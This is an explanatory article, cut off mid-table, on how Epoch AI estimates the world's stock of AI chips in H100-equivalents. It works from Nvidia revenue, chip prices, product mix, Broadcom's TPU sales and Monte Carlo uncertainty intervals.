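# Estimating the world's stock of AI chips from sales data, and the gap between the last reported quarter and today

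## What a count of the world's AI chips includes

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models in data centers. Both tasks require enormous numbers of multiplications and additions, most of which can run at the same time, and an AI chip does them far faster and more cheaply than a laptop's general-purpose processor. A leading chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and draws around 1,000 watts at full load. The largest AI projects use tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips.

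A handful of companies design nearly all of these chips. Nvidia, the largest, accounted for about half of the AI chips sold by late 2025 and over 66% of their computing power, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Its AI chips are called GPUs (graphics processing units) because they descend from graphics chips. The two generations that matter most for recent counts are Hopper, whose best-known model is the H100, and Blackwell, which includes the B200 and B300. Google designs the TPU with the help of the chip company Broadcom. Amazon designs Trainium and the older Inferentia, and AMD sells a line called Instinct. In China, Huawei designs the Ascend series, and Cambricon, a smaller firm, designs the Siyuan series.

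Nobody publishes a count of all these chips. Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter and occasionally gives a rounded unit count, but Google does not disclose how many TPUs it buys. Epoch AI, a research organization that studies AI trends, therefore estimates the total from company accounts, chip prices and scattered disclosures. Most public statements about the world total rely on its open database, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Company reports come out months after the chips are delivered, so any figure for the present is partly a projection.

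Forecasters want a world total mainly because the supply of chips limits how large a model anyone can train and how many copies of it can run. Calculating each country's share also requires a total. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Estimates of electricity use depend on a total too. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the power draw of the chips in its database at over 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City. Servers, cooling and other overheads roughly double that.

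### Stock, quarterly sales, and what Epoch tries to count

The *stock* is the total computing power of all AI chips sold up to a date, less retirements where an estimator counts them. *Quarterly sales* are the computing power of the chips sold in one quarter. In the late January 2026 version of Epoch AI's database, sales in the third quarter of 2025 come to about 3.9 million H100-equivalents (a unit explained below), and all sales from the start of 2022 through that quarter come to about 16.5 million. The stock and quarterly sales can grow at different rates, and people often confuse them, so it is worth checking which one a headline refers to.

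"How many chips there are" can also refer to any of four quantities: the number made, sold, installed or in use. A factory may have made chips that nobody has bought. A customer may have received chips but not installed them because the building, racks or power supply is not ready. Installed chips may also sit idle part of the time. Cambricon's annual report for 2025 shows the gap between chips made and sold. The company produced 127,673 units across all its product lines and sold 117,436, so about 8% of the year's production had not reached a customer.

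Epoch AI tries to count delivered chips, meaning those ready for installation or use, whether or not they are running yet. It cannot apply this definition consistently because the evidence differs by company. Its TPU figures reflect what Broadcom manufactured. For Amazon, it relies on a statement that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", which Epoch AI notes could mean delivered or operational. The total is therefore a slight mix of measures, closest to deliveries. It will exceed the number of chips running at any moment, by an amount that depends on how long installation takes.

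A world total does not show who owns the chips, who uses them, or how much computing power any one developer could put into a single model. Epoch tracks ownership and use in other databases. The newest, described in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), covers five leading AI developers.

### The H100-equivalent

Adding up chips by number would give a poor measure, because they differ so much in power. Epoch converts each model into H100-equivalents, written H100e, using the Nvidia H100 as the yardstick because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. For any one model of chip,

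H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's peak dense 8-bit operations per second)

and the world figure is the sum over all models. "8-bit" refers to how many binary digits the chip uses to hold each number; fewer digits mean rougher numbers and faster arithmetic. "Dense" means that the figure takes no credit for a mode in which some chips skip over zeros. Google's TPU v7 performs about 2.3 times as many such operations per second as an H100, so a million of them are 2.3 million H100e.

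Converting chip counts to H100 equivalents (H100e) can reverse the ranking of two models. According to Epoch's January 2026 estimates, Nvidia sold about 325,000 H20s, a model it had weakened to comply with American export rules on China, and about 201,000 of the new B200s in the last quarter of 2024. In H100e, the H20s come to about 49,000 and the B200s to about 508,000. Across the whole database, the average chip sold in 2022 was equivalent to about a third of an H100, and the average chip sold in 2025 to about 1.2 H100s.

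Every input to the formula comes from a specification sheet. Epoch calls the unit an imperfect proxy, and the unit leaves out at least three factors that affect real performance.

The formula does not include memory. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80, but each counts as exactly one H100e. The B300 has about 100 gigabytes more than the B200, but the database gives them the same weight. The formula also leaves out networking (the links that let thousands of chips work on one problem) and utilization (the share of peak speed that a chip reaches on real work). Two stocks with equal H100e could therefore differ noticeably in how much work they get done.

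The choice of 8-bit arithmetic is a less serious problem, but it can distort some comparisons. On most chips, halving the number of bits doubles the speed, so the ratio of one chip to another is the same at 8 bits as at 16. Cambricon's Siyuan 590 is an exception. Its published speeds are 512 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 345 trillion at 16, which make it worth 0.26 of an H100 by the first measure and about 0.35 by the second. Huawei's Ascend 910C has no published 8-bit figure, so Epoch assumes twice the 16-bit one. Both companies have a small share of the world total, so errors in these figures would affect an estimate of China's computing power much more than an estimate of the world's.

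Memory and networking matter more, at least for some purposes. A model writes text piece by piece, and for each piece the chips have to fetch the model's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Li (2026) therefore proposed, in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, an index that rates chips for inference (running finished models) on memory and communication between chips as well as on operations per second. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applied the index to the sales data and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks in many steps) had grown 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, while capacity in 8-bit operations had grown 2.6 times.

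Both figures describe the same chips over the same year, but they differ by a factor of almost 1.8. Using H100e to estimate how many AI agents the world could run would therefore understate that year's growth by over 40%. H100e is a more natural unit for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into one model, because it also measures operations. However, it doesn't measure how close to peak speed the chips run.

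### What falls outside the count

Epoch counts chips from the six designers named above and leaves out the rest, which it believes account for under 10% of the world's AI computing power. Meta is probably the most visible omission. It disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips, but most of these are likely older models, each with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. Microsoft has deployed some of its Maia chips but disclosed little about them. Intel missed a target of $500 million in Gaudi sales in 2024, then talked of selling 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3s in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100 on paper. Epoch doubts that Intel sold that many, and even if it did, they would amount to about 2% of that year's world sales. The count also omits chips from the startups Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova.

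The 10% ceiling is based on what Epoch describes as fairly shallow research on most individual companies, on supply chain estimates, and on the informal reasoning that a company as big in AI chips as AMD would have been noticed. The supply of parts provides a partial check. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory and a packaging process called CoWoS that joins the memory to the processor. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the four largest designers took around 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025, by value. That leaves about a tenth for everyone else, including companies that Epoch does track, so a large uncounted designer would be hard to fit in. The check is not conclusive, because it measures the value of parts and not computing power.

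Epoch also leaves out gaming graphics cards, professional workstation cards, chips for self-driving cars, and ordinary computers and phones. People run small models on these, but close to 90% of Nvidia's revenue in recent years has come from data centers, and its other products are poorly suited to large AI jobs.

The count starts in 2022 for Nvidia, around the end of 2022 for Google, and only in 2024 for the others. An older Epoch AI series on Nvidia alone gives a sense of how much this leaves out. It estimates that the stock of Nvidia chips at the end of 2021 could perform about 3.3 × 10²⁰ operations per second, equivalent to some 330,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. That is under 2% of the sales that the newer database records from 2022 through late 2025.

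### Why retired chips make little difference

Chips fail, and owners replace them with better ones. Epoch thinks an AI chip typically lasts three to six years, but it doesn't subtract retired chips from its count because it believes sales have grown too fast for old chips to matter.

If every chip stopped working exactly four years after its sale, the total at the end of 2025 would not change, because the database does not include chips sold before 2022. By the end of 2026, the total would lose all the chips sold in 2022, about 0.28 million H100e. By the end of 2027, it would also lose those sold in 2023, another 1.3 million. Together these losses come to about 1.6 million H100e, compared with a stock that had already passed 15 million by late 2025.

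Assuming a shorter chip life does not change the total much either. If chips lasted only three years, those sold in 2022 would drop out of the stock at the end of 2025, reducing the total in the January 2026 database by 1.6%. A two-year life would reduce it by about 9%.

There is a general rule behind these numbers. If sales grow by a factor *g* each year and chips last *L* years, then the share of all chips sold so far that have already retired is

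retired share = 1 ÷ *g*ᴸ

because total sales up to any date grow by the same factor *g*, and the retired chips are simply the total as it stood *L* years ago. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that pace a four-year life gives 1 ÷ 39, or 2.6%.

Epoch's choice to ignore retired chips looks right for now, but it depends on sales continuing to grow fast. If sales grew by only 1.5 times a year for long enough, a fifth of all chips ever sold would have retired, and a total that included them would be much too high. Ignoring retirements also distorts total computing power less than it distorts the number of chips, because older chips are less powerful. Sales from 2022 make up about 4% of the chips in the database but only 1.6% of its computing power in H100e.

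Chips can stop being used to train frontier models before they are retired. For Nvidia's V100 and later designs, Epoch found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. Many of the chips would have kept running smaller jobs after that.

### The totals so far

Epoch's totals have risen steeply since early 2025, partly because the world bought more chips and partly because Epoch widened what it counted. The last row below is calculated from Epoch's figures and is not a total Epoch has stated.

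| Date of figure | Whose chips | Sales data run to | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Nvidia only | End of 2024 | About 4 million H100s |
| January 2026 | Five designers | About October 2025 | Over 15 million H100e |
| Later in 2026 | Six designers | End of 2025 | About 20 million H100e |
| November 2026 (calculated) | All tracked designers | Mid-2026 | About 32 million H100e |

The February 2025 figure comes from the older Nvidia series, which used 16-bit operations, though this makes little difference for Nvidia's chips. The series seems to have allowed for some retirements, since its figure for the 2017 Volta generation declines after 2022, and a running total of sales cannot decline. The newer database gives Nvidia about 4.7 million H100e for 2022 through 2024. Half a million of those come from Blackwell chips, which the older series did not yet include, so the two agree fairly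 well.

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates the second figure to January 8, 2026, but the company accounts behind it ended on October 26, 2025 for Nvidia and November 2 for Broadcom. The figure therefore leaves out most of the last quarter of 2025. Adding the rest of that quarter and a sixth designer, Cambricon, brought the total to about 20 million, over half of it sold in 2025. A separate Epoch AI estimate that the world stock tripled during 2025 supports this total. The January database has 6.9 million H100e sold by the end of 2024, and three times that is just under 21 million.

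Epoch also says that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI *chips* by late 2025. This count matches the total of 20 million H100e by coincidence. The many weak chips from earlier years offset the strong ones from 2025, so the average chip in the stock was equivalent to about one H100. Newer models are each equivalent to two and a half H100s, so the H100e total will grow faster than the chip count.

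The estimate for mid-2026 starts from the stock a year earlier. The January database implies 12.6 million H100e by the end of June 2025, or a little over 12 million after correcting for an estimate of Amazon's chips that Epoch later cut. Multiplying the corrected figure by Li's growth factor of 2.6 gives about 32 million. This could easily be off by a few million, because the two inputs come from versions of the database ten months apart and Epoch may have revised the earlier quarters in between.

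## From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia sells by dividing the company's quarterly revenue by the chips' prices. Nvidia's market share is so large that this calculation affects the world total more than the calculations for all other designers combined.

For each chip model in each quarter, it works like this:

units = revenue × model's share ÷ price

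H100e = units × performance ratio

*Revenue* is what Nvidia earned from AI hardware in the quarter, and the *model's share* is the fraction from one chip model. *Price* is the chip's average selling price, meaning the revenue Nvidia receives per chip across all buyers. The *performance ratio* is the chip's peak 8-bit speed divided by the H100's. Suppose a company earned $10 billion from AI hardware, and 60% of it came from a chip that sold for $30,000 on average. It would have sold 200,000 of those chips. If each is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, they add 500,000 H100e to the stock.

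Only the revenue comes from Nvidia's accounts. Epoch infers the shares mainly from what Nvidia's executives tell investors, and the prices from press reports and analysts' estimates.

### Finding the revenue that comes from AI chips

Nvidia's Data Center division sells AI chips along with the cables and switches that connect them. Nvidia splits the division's revenue into Compute and Networking, and Epoch uses only the Compute revenue.

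| Period | Data Center revenue | Compute revenue | Compute share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 to January 2023 | $15.0 billion | $11.3 billion | 75% (assumed) |
| February 2023 to January 2024 | $47.5 billion | $38.9 billion | 82% |
| February 2024 to January 2025 | $115.3 billion | $102.3 billion | 89% |
| February to October 2025 | $131.4 billion | $111.0 billion | 84% |

Epoch had no explicit breakdown for 2022, so it assumed that Compute made up 75% of the total. The assumption matters little now, because 2022 sales are a small part of the stock.

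Compute revenue also includes Nvidia's software and cloud service, which together brought in about $2 billion of the roughly $100 billion total in 2024. Epoch assumes that hardware makes up 95% to 99% of Compute revenue and removes the rest. Leaving the cloud revenue in would count some chips twice, since Nvidia's cloud runs mostly on chips that Nvidia has sold to other companies and then rents back.

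In 2026 Nvidia began dividing Data Center revenue by type of customer, with the largest cloud and internet companies in one group and all other buyers in another (Nvidia, 2026). This breakdown is useful for studying who buys chips, but it doesn't help to count them. Nvidia's executives still gave investors the older breakdown for the first quarter under the new system. The transcript in Moomoo's *Nvidia Q1 FY2027 Earnings Conference Call* lists $60 billion of Compute revenue and $15 billion of Networking revenue for February to April 2026.

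Networking revenue had nearly tripled in a year, while Compute revenue had grown by 77%, so Compute's share of the total had fallen to 80%, from 84% in August to October 2025. Applying the older share to the new quarter would have overstated Compute revenue by about $3 billion, or 5%. Nvidia's reported Data Center revenue has since grown to $107.6 billion for August to October 2026, so each percentage point of error in the Compute share now changes the estimate of Compute revenue by over $1 billion.

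Nvidia's newer products will make this step harder. In August 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced that Groq 3 LPX, a specialized chip for running finished models, was in full production. It also announced that SpaceXAI would deploy Nvidia's Vera general-purpose server processors. Nvidia's definition of Compute includes such processors. If their sales become large, an estimator will have to subtract that revenue before dividing by the price of a GPU.

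### Splitting the revenue among chip models

A company's *product mix* is how its sales divide among its models. Nvidia doesn't report this consistently, but its executives often discuss it on earnings calls. For the quarter that ended in January 2025, they reported $11 billion of revenue from Blackwell chips, just under a third of Data Center revenue. They said Blackwell made up "nearly 70%" of Compute revenue in the next quarter. By the quarter that ended in October 2025, the B300 made up two-thirds of Blackwell revenue.

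Sales of the older models can be easier to estimate because executives sometimes state them in dollars. VectorShift, which summarizes earnings calls, lists about $2 billion for Hopper (the H100 and H200) and about $50 million for the H20 in that October quarter. For the chips Nvidia designed to comply with export rules on China, Epoch also uses China's share of Nvidia's sales. China accounted for 19% of Data Center sales while Nvidia could sell the A800 and H800 there, so Epoch attributes around 20% of revenue through late 2023 to those two chips.

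To simplify the mix, Epoch counts the H100 and H200 as one product, since they have the same 8-bit speed and Nvidia never reported them separately. It also groups the B100, which probably sold in small numbers, with the B200.

Epoch also sets sales of the L40, a cheaper data center chip, to zero, so it counts L40 revenue as revenue from better chips. One analyst forecast $2 billion to $3 billion of L40 sales in 2023. If that forecast was right and Epoch counted all of that revenue as H100 revenue, then 65,000 to 98,000 of the roughly 890,000 H100s it counts for 2023 were never sold. That would be a 7% to 11% error in the 2023 H100 count, but a very small error in the estimate of today's stock.

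### What a chip sells for

Nvidia doesn't publish a price list for its leading AI chips. Large buyers negotiate discounts, and it is often unclear whether a price in a press report is for a bare chip or for a chip's share of a complete server. Epoch therefore uses a price range for each chip. The central price in the table is the geometric mean, the square root of the product of the low and high prices, which differs from both by the same factor.

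| Chip | Year of sale | Price range | Central price |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 2023 | $27,000–35,000 | $30,700 |
| H100 and H200 | 2024 | $25,000–32,000 | $28,200 |
| H100 and H200 | 2025 | $22,000–30,000 | $25,600 |
| H20 | 2024 | $10,000–15,000 | $12,200 |
| H20 | 2025 | $10,000–13,000 | $11,400 |
| B200 | All | $33,000–42,000 | $37,000 |
| B300 | All | $38,000–49,000 | $43,000 |

The evidence on average price is best for the H100. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company had made $100 billion from 4 million Hopper GPUs outside China, which works out to $25,000 each. Both numbers look rounded. Epoch attributes about $126 billion of Compute revenue to Hopper, which would put the average nearer $30,000.

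Press reports give prices both above and below these figures. CNBC wrote in March 2024 that analysts put the price between $25,000 and $40,000. In September 2024, the research firm SemiAnalysis told the *Financial Times* that Nvidia was charging $20,000 to $23,000 after a price cut. Epoch set its 2024 range somewhat above the lowest reports, partly because of Huang's statement and partly because some of the revenue comes from servers.

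The H200 probably pushed the average up as well. It has 61 gigabytes more memory than the H100, and this kind of memory costs $10 to $20 per gigabyte, so each H200 costs Nvidia about $1,000 more to make. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so a chip's price is about four times its production cost. At that margin, the extra memory would add about $4,000 to the price.

Reports of the H20's price agree fairly well. Reuters gave a price of $12,000 to $15,000 in February 2024, and the website TechPowerUp gave $12,000 that July. Analysts estimated that Nvidia shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024 for over $12 billion. Epoch AI's database lists about 963,000 for that year, but this agreement is only a weak check because Epoch used the analysts' figure when it chose its price range.

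Epoch estimated the price of a B200 in two ways. It looked for the price of the chip alone, which Huang said in March 2024 would be $30,000 to $40,000. It also added up the cost of the parts, about $6,400, which implies a price of $25,000 to $32,000 at a gross margin of 75% to 80%. Epoch considers this second estimate less credible than financial reporting because nobody outside Nvidia knows the margin on this chip.

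The other way starts from the price of a server rack. Most buyers get the B200 in a rack called the NVL72, which holds 72 GPUs along with general-purpose processors and networking equipment. SemiAnalysis put the price of a rack at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU, while the bank HSBC put it at $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU. Part of that price counts as Nvidia's Networking revenue, which Epoch has already excluded. Networking brought in 18% of Data Center revenue at the time, a rough upper limit on its share of a rack's price. Subtracting the full 18% from SemiAnalysis's figures leaves $36,000 to $40,000, close to Epoch's $35,000 to $40,000. Epoch then widened its range to $33,000 to $42,000, a step it calls "somewhat unprincipled".

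Epoch gets its B300 price range by adding 10% to 20% to its B200 range. HSBC put the price of a B300 rack at $3 million, about 15% more than the B200 version. The B300 also has about 100 gigabytes of extra memory, which would add around $6,000 to its price if the memory cost $15 per gigabyte and Nvidia earned its usual margin. Apple reportedly paid more, $3.7 million to $4 million per rack, or $51,000 to $55,000 per GPU. Apple buys far fewer AI chips than the big cloud companies, so it probably got a smaller discount.

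### The problem of servers sold as a bundle

When Nvidia sells a complete server, its Compute revenue includes the server's processors and other parts as well as the GPUs, so dividing that revenue by the price of a bare GPU would overestimate the number of chips.

The error could be large if Nvidia sold all its GPUs in complete servers. By one estimate, a server with eight H100s cost about 38% more than the eight GPUs alone, which means about 27.5% of its price went to other parts. But most buyers of H100 servers got them from companies such as Dell and Supermicro, which bought the GPUs from Nvidia and assembled the rest. A 2023 article estimated that servers packaged by Nvidia brought in 20% of its Data Center revenue. If so, parts other than GPUs made up about 5.5% of that revenue (27.5% of 20%), and treating it all as GPU sales would have inflated the H100 count by about 6%. Epoch made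 its price ranges wide enough to allow for this error instead of modeling the server market in detail.

The problem is harder to avoid with Blackwell, because customers normally buy the chip as part of a rack. Nvidia said that by April 2025 the largest cloud companies were deploying nearly 1,000 NVL72 racks per week. At $2 million to $3 million of revenue per rack, that would be $26 billion to $39 billion per quarter, most of the Data Center division's $41 billion in revenue the next quarter.

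Epoch therefore uses rack-based prices and speed ratings for all B200s and B300s. The rack versions are rated about 10% faster than the standalone chips. If many buyers bought standalone chips instead, Nvidia sold more Blackwell GPUs than Epoch estimates, but each was somewhat less powerful.

### One row in full: the B300 in the third quarter of 2025

According to the version of Epoch's database current in late January 2026, Nvidia sold 541,067 B300s from July through September 2025. At $43,000 each, they brought in $23.3 billion. Each B300 counts as about 2.53 H100s, so the total is 1.37 million H100 equivalents (H100e).

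A reader can get close to this number from public figures. Nvidia (2025) reported $51.2 billion of Data Center revenue for the fiscal quarter that ended on October 26, 2025. According to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*, $43.03 billion of that was Compute. The rest is arithmetic:

1. Removing 3% for software and cloud, the middle of Epoch's range, leaves $41.7 billion.
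2. Subtracting about $2 billion for Hopper and $50 million for the H20 leaves $39.7 billion for Blackwell.
3. Two-thirds of that, or $26.5 billion, came from the B300.
4. Dividing by $43,000 gives about 615,000 chips.

Epoch's own rows imply about 630,000 for the same fiscal quarter, a difference of 2%. To convert fiscal quarters into calendar quarters, Epoch assumes that Nvidia sells chips at a constant rate within each fiscal quarter. Sixty-five of the fiscal quarter's 91 days fell by the end of September, so about 450,000 of the 630,000 chips belong to the third calendar quarter. Most of July fell in the previous fiscal quarter, when Nvidia was selling B300s about half as fast, and it adds another 91,000, for a total of 541,000.

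The revenue in this example is firm and the two-thirds share comes from Nvidia, so the price is the weakest input. Keeping the $23.3 billion fixed and changing only the price gives:

| Average selling price | B300s sold | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| $38,000 | 612,000 | 1.55 million |
| $43,000 | 541,000 | 1.37 million |
| $49,000 | 475,000 | 1.20 million |

For a given revenue, a lower price per chip means Nvidia sold more chips. The low end of Epoch's price range raises the estimated number of chips by about 13%, and the high end lowers it by about 12%.

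Epoch AI has updated the database since January, most recently on November 24, 2026, so the current row may differ. The row probably hadn't changed much when Epoch later analyzed how much performance each dollar buys. That analysis lists $23.4 billion of B300 spending for the same quarter, after a small adjustment for inflation.

### Monte Carlo simulation and the 90% intervals

Other inputs are uncertain too. The software share could be 1% or 5%, and the B300's share of Blackwell might be a little above or below two-thirds. Trying every combination of low and high values by hand would take a long time and would give too much weight to extreme cases in which every input is wrong in the same direction.

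Epoch uses *Monte Carlo simulation* instead. Each run picks a random value for every uncertain input, from the range that Epoch considers plausible, and calculates the number of chips. This is repeated many times. For the October 2025 fiscal quarter, one run might use a hardware share of 97%, a B300 share of 64% and a price of $41,000, which gives about 620,000 B300s. Another might use 96%, 70% and $47,000, which gives about 585,000. The published estimate is the median result, and the 90% interval excludes the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of results.

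The interval for the B300 row runs from 461,000 to 638,000 chips, or 1.16 million to 1.61 million H100e, so the top is 38% above the bottom. The price range of $38,000 to $49,000 would by itself produce a 29% difference. If that range is also a 90% interval and the inputs vary independently, price accounts for about 60% of the variance. Better price data would therefore narrow the estimate more than better data on all the other inputs combined.

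Epoch AI notes that most intervals in its database span a factor of about two. Those for Nvidia's newest chips are narrower. The A100's interval is wider than those of the newest chips, at a factor of about 1.7, because its price could have been anywhere from $10,000 to $15,000.

The simulation can also use outside evidence. Epoch AI did this when it estimated the total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips, because it had to count the H200 separately from the H100. It assumed that the H200's share of Hopper sales had followed an S-shaped curve, drew many possible curves at random, and gave more weight to those that fit six pieces of public evidence. That evidence suggested, for example, that the H200 made up about 5% of Hopper shipments in the second quarter of 2024 and about 85% by the first quarter of 2025.

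The intervals in the sales database reflect only the uncertainty that Epoch included. If the true average price of a B300 was $52,000, the whole interval is too high, and running the simulation more times would not fix it. The "90%" is a judgment because it depends on price ranges that Epoch chose by judgment. For Nvidia, the H100e intervals also leave out uncertainty about the chips' speed, because Epoch multiplies the low, middle and high unit counts by the same performance ratio.

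### Why adding quarters does not average price errors away

Adding up many uncertain numbers often gives a fairly precise total, because some are too high and others too low. That only works when the errors are independent, and the errors in estimates of Nvidia's prices mostly aren't.

Epoch uses one price range for all H100s and H200s sold in 2024. If the true average price that year was $25,000 instead of $28,200, the estimates for each quarter and for their total are about 11% too low. The published intervals for Hopper fit this pattern, running from about 15% below the central estimate to about 17% above it in all four quarters.

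Epoch's central estimates for the four quarters add up to 2.67 million chips. The 90% interval for the year would be roughly 2.47 million to 2.91 million if the quarters' errors were independent, and 2.28 million to 3.14 million, about twice as wide, if they were perfectly correlated. The correct interval is probably closer to the wider one, because so much of the uncertainty comes from price.

Estimates for different chips also share errors. Epoch built the B300's price range by adding a premium to the B200's, so if the B200 range is too high, the B300 range probably is as well. If both central prices are 10% above the true ones, Epoch's count of 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025 should be about 2.8 million, which would close more than half of the gap to the 3 million Nvidia has disclosed. A wrong assumption about server parts could also affect the Hopper and Blackwell estimates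 in the same direction.

For a total across several rows of the database, adding the low ends together and the high ends together gives an interval that is somewhat too wide, but treating the rows as independent would be a worse mistake.

### Why the split between generations changes total compute

If Epoch gets the product mix wrong by assigning too much revenue to Hopper, it assigns too little to Blackwell. Total revenue is unaffected, but the estimate of total computing power is wrong because a dollar buys more operations per second in one generation than in another. The table shows what $1 billion buys at Epoch's 2025 prices.

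| Chip | Price | Chips per $1 billion | H100e per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | $11,400 | 87,700 | 13,100 |
| H100 and H200 | $25,600 | 39,100 | 39,100 |
| B300 | $43,000 | 23,300 | 58,800 |
| B200 | $37,000 | 27,000 | 68,300 |

Suppose Epoch attributed 5% of Nvidia's Compute revenue from February to October 2025, about $5.6 billion, to Hopper chips when it came from B200s. Correcting this would remove about 217,000 Hopper chips from the estimate and add 150,000 B200s. The number of chips would fall by 67,000, but total computing power would rise by about 162,000 H100e. That increase is under 3% of the computing power Nvidia sold in the period, so a mistake of this size matters less than a plausible mistake in price.

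The B200 ranks ahead of the B300 here only because H100e excludes memory and counts only 8-bit operations. Epoch's analysis of performance per dollar instead multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. On that measure, B300s provide about a third more performance per dollar than B200s.

Over longer periods the mix has a large effect. By the same measure, the average dollar spent on AI chips in 2025 bought 91% more performance than in 2024. Epoch held the price of every chip except the H100 and H200 constant, apart from inflation, so nearly all of the improvement came from buyers switching to better chips. An estimator who assumed the 2024 mix for 2025 would have missed almost half the computing power bought that year.

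### AMD: the same method with one more unknown

Epoch uses the same formula for AMD's Instinct chips, but it first has to estimate their revenue. AMD reports a single data center figure that combines Instinct with EPYC, its general-purpose server processors, and rarely says how much comes from each.

Epoch relied mostly on two statements from AMD: that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024, and that revenue from its MI300 chips passed $1 billion for the first time in the second quarter of that year. Epoch filled in the other quarters of 2024 to fit these figures, with Instinct's share of data center revenue rising from about 30% to 47%.

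The estimates for 2025 are much less precise. American export controls blocked a chip that AMD had designed for China, and demand for the new MI325X was weak, so Epoch thinks Instinct's share fell to between 25% and 40% in the second quarter. That is $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion. The high figure is about 60% above the low one, even before accounting for uncertainty about prices.

AMD's prices are also less certain. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) treats every price within a chip's range as equally likely. The range for the MI325X is $10,000 to $20,000, with the low end allowing for discounts to large buyers. The resulting interval for that chip in the third quarter of 2025 is about 8,000 to 36,000 units.

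The mix also has problems. Epoch describes sales of the MI300A, a chip AMD supplied for the El Capitan supercomputer, as tapering off after the third quarter of 2024, but its January 2026 database shows them rising from 43,500 in that quarter to 52,300 in the next.

These weaknesses have little effect on the world total. In the third quarter of 2025, AMD's chips came to about 0.2 million H100e, compared with 2.4 million for Nvidia's. Moving the B300's price from one end of its range to the other changes that quarter's total by about 0.35 million, which is more than AMD's chips added.

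## Counting chips whose maker reports no sales

Google designs TPUs mainly for its own data centers, so for years it had no TPU sales to report. Huawei sells its Ascend chips, but the available counts come from outside analysts and the press. Cambricon publishes a unit count, but it includes cheap products as well as AI chips. Epoch therefore needs a different method for each of these companies. For Amazon's Trainium2, it can rely on a number that Amazon announced.

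### Finding Google's spending in Broadcom's accounts

Google decides on a TPU's overall architecture. Broadcom works out the physical design, orders the chips from the manufacturer TSMC and sells them to Google. Google's spending on TPUs is therefore part of Broadcom's revenue, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how to separate it from the rest.

Broadcom reports its AI semiconductor revenue every quarter, but the figure combines custom chips, such as the TPU, with networking products. Its executives have said that custom chips make up roughly 65% to 70% of the total. In fiscal 2024 the total was $12.2 billion, so custom chips brought in about $8 billion to $8.5 billion. Google and Meta were the two main buyers. Meta disclosed its spending with Broadcom, about $987 million, because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, was on Meta's board. Subtracting Meta's spending leaves $7 billion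 to $7.5 billion for Google.

The evidence for fiscal 2025 is rougher. AI semiconductor revenue was almost exactly $20 billion, so if custom chips made up 65% of it, they brought in about $13 billion. One research firm estimated that Google accounted for 90% of this, or roughly $12 billion. Epoch also scaled up Google's 2024 spending by 75%, the growth in Google's total capital expenditure, and got $12 billion to $13 billion. The top of that range would leave nothing for Meta or any other customer, so this method is only a loose check. Other analysts' models put Google's spending between $11 billion and $13 billion, a fairly narrow range compared with the uncertainty about prices.

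Estimating the TPU share of Broadcom's custom chip revenue became harder in 2026 because Broadcom gained more large customers. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* lists TPUs for Anthropic and custom chips for OpenAI and Meta among the products with growing shipments. Anthropic's TPUs belong in a count of TPUs, but Anthropic may not pay the same price as Google. Errors in the share also involve more money as revenue grows. Broadcom expected $21.7 billion of AI semiconductor revenue in the next quarter alone, more than in all of fiscal 2025. If custom chips are still 65% of that, an error of ten percentage points in the TPU share comes to $1.4 billion.

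### What Google pays for a TPU

Nobody publishes TPU prices, so Epoch AI estimates what each chip costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit. The cost has four parts: the logic die (the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic), the high-bandwidth memory, the packaging that joins them, and everything else, including power hardware, the circuit board, assembly and testing. The cost of a logic die depends on the price of a silicon wafer, the size of the die, and the share of dies that work. Epoch leaves out networking because Broadcom counts networking separately from custom chips.

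The price then follows from Broadcom's gross margin, which is the share of the price left after production costs:

price = cost ÷ (1 − margin)

A chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,000 at a 50% margin, $2,500 at 60%, and about $2,860 at 65%. Epoch considers all three margins plausible, so even a perfect estimate of production cost would leave the price uncertain by a factor of 1.4.

Broadcom's executives have described its AI chip margins differently over time. In early 2024, Tan said custom chips could earn margins similar to the company's overall margin, which was then around 75%. During 2025, executives consistently said the margins were lower than that, and the bank UBS estimated 55%. On the earnings call for the first quarter of fiscal 2026, Tan rejected a suggestion that the margin was 45% to 50% and said AI chips would earn about as much as Broadcom's other semiconductors,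 whose margin was 68% that quarter. Executives have a reason to present margins favorably to investors, so UBS's lower estimate deserves some weight.

The table gives the resulting prices. The last two columns use the performance ratios in Epoch AI's January 2026 database and, for the v7, the ratio of about 2.3 given earlier.

| TPU | Production cost | Price to Google | Median price | H100e per chip | H100e per $1 billion |
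|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4i | $700–1,100 | $1,700–3,200 | $2,300 | 0.07 | 30,000 |
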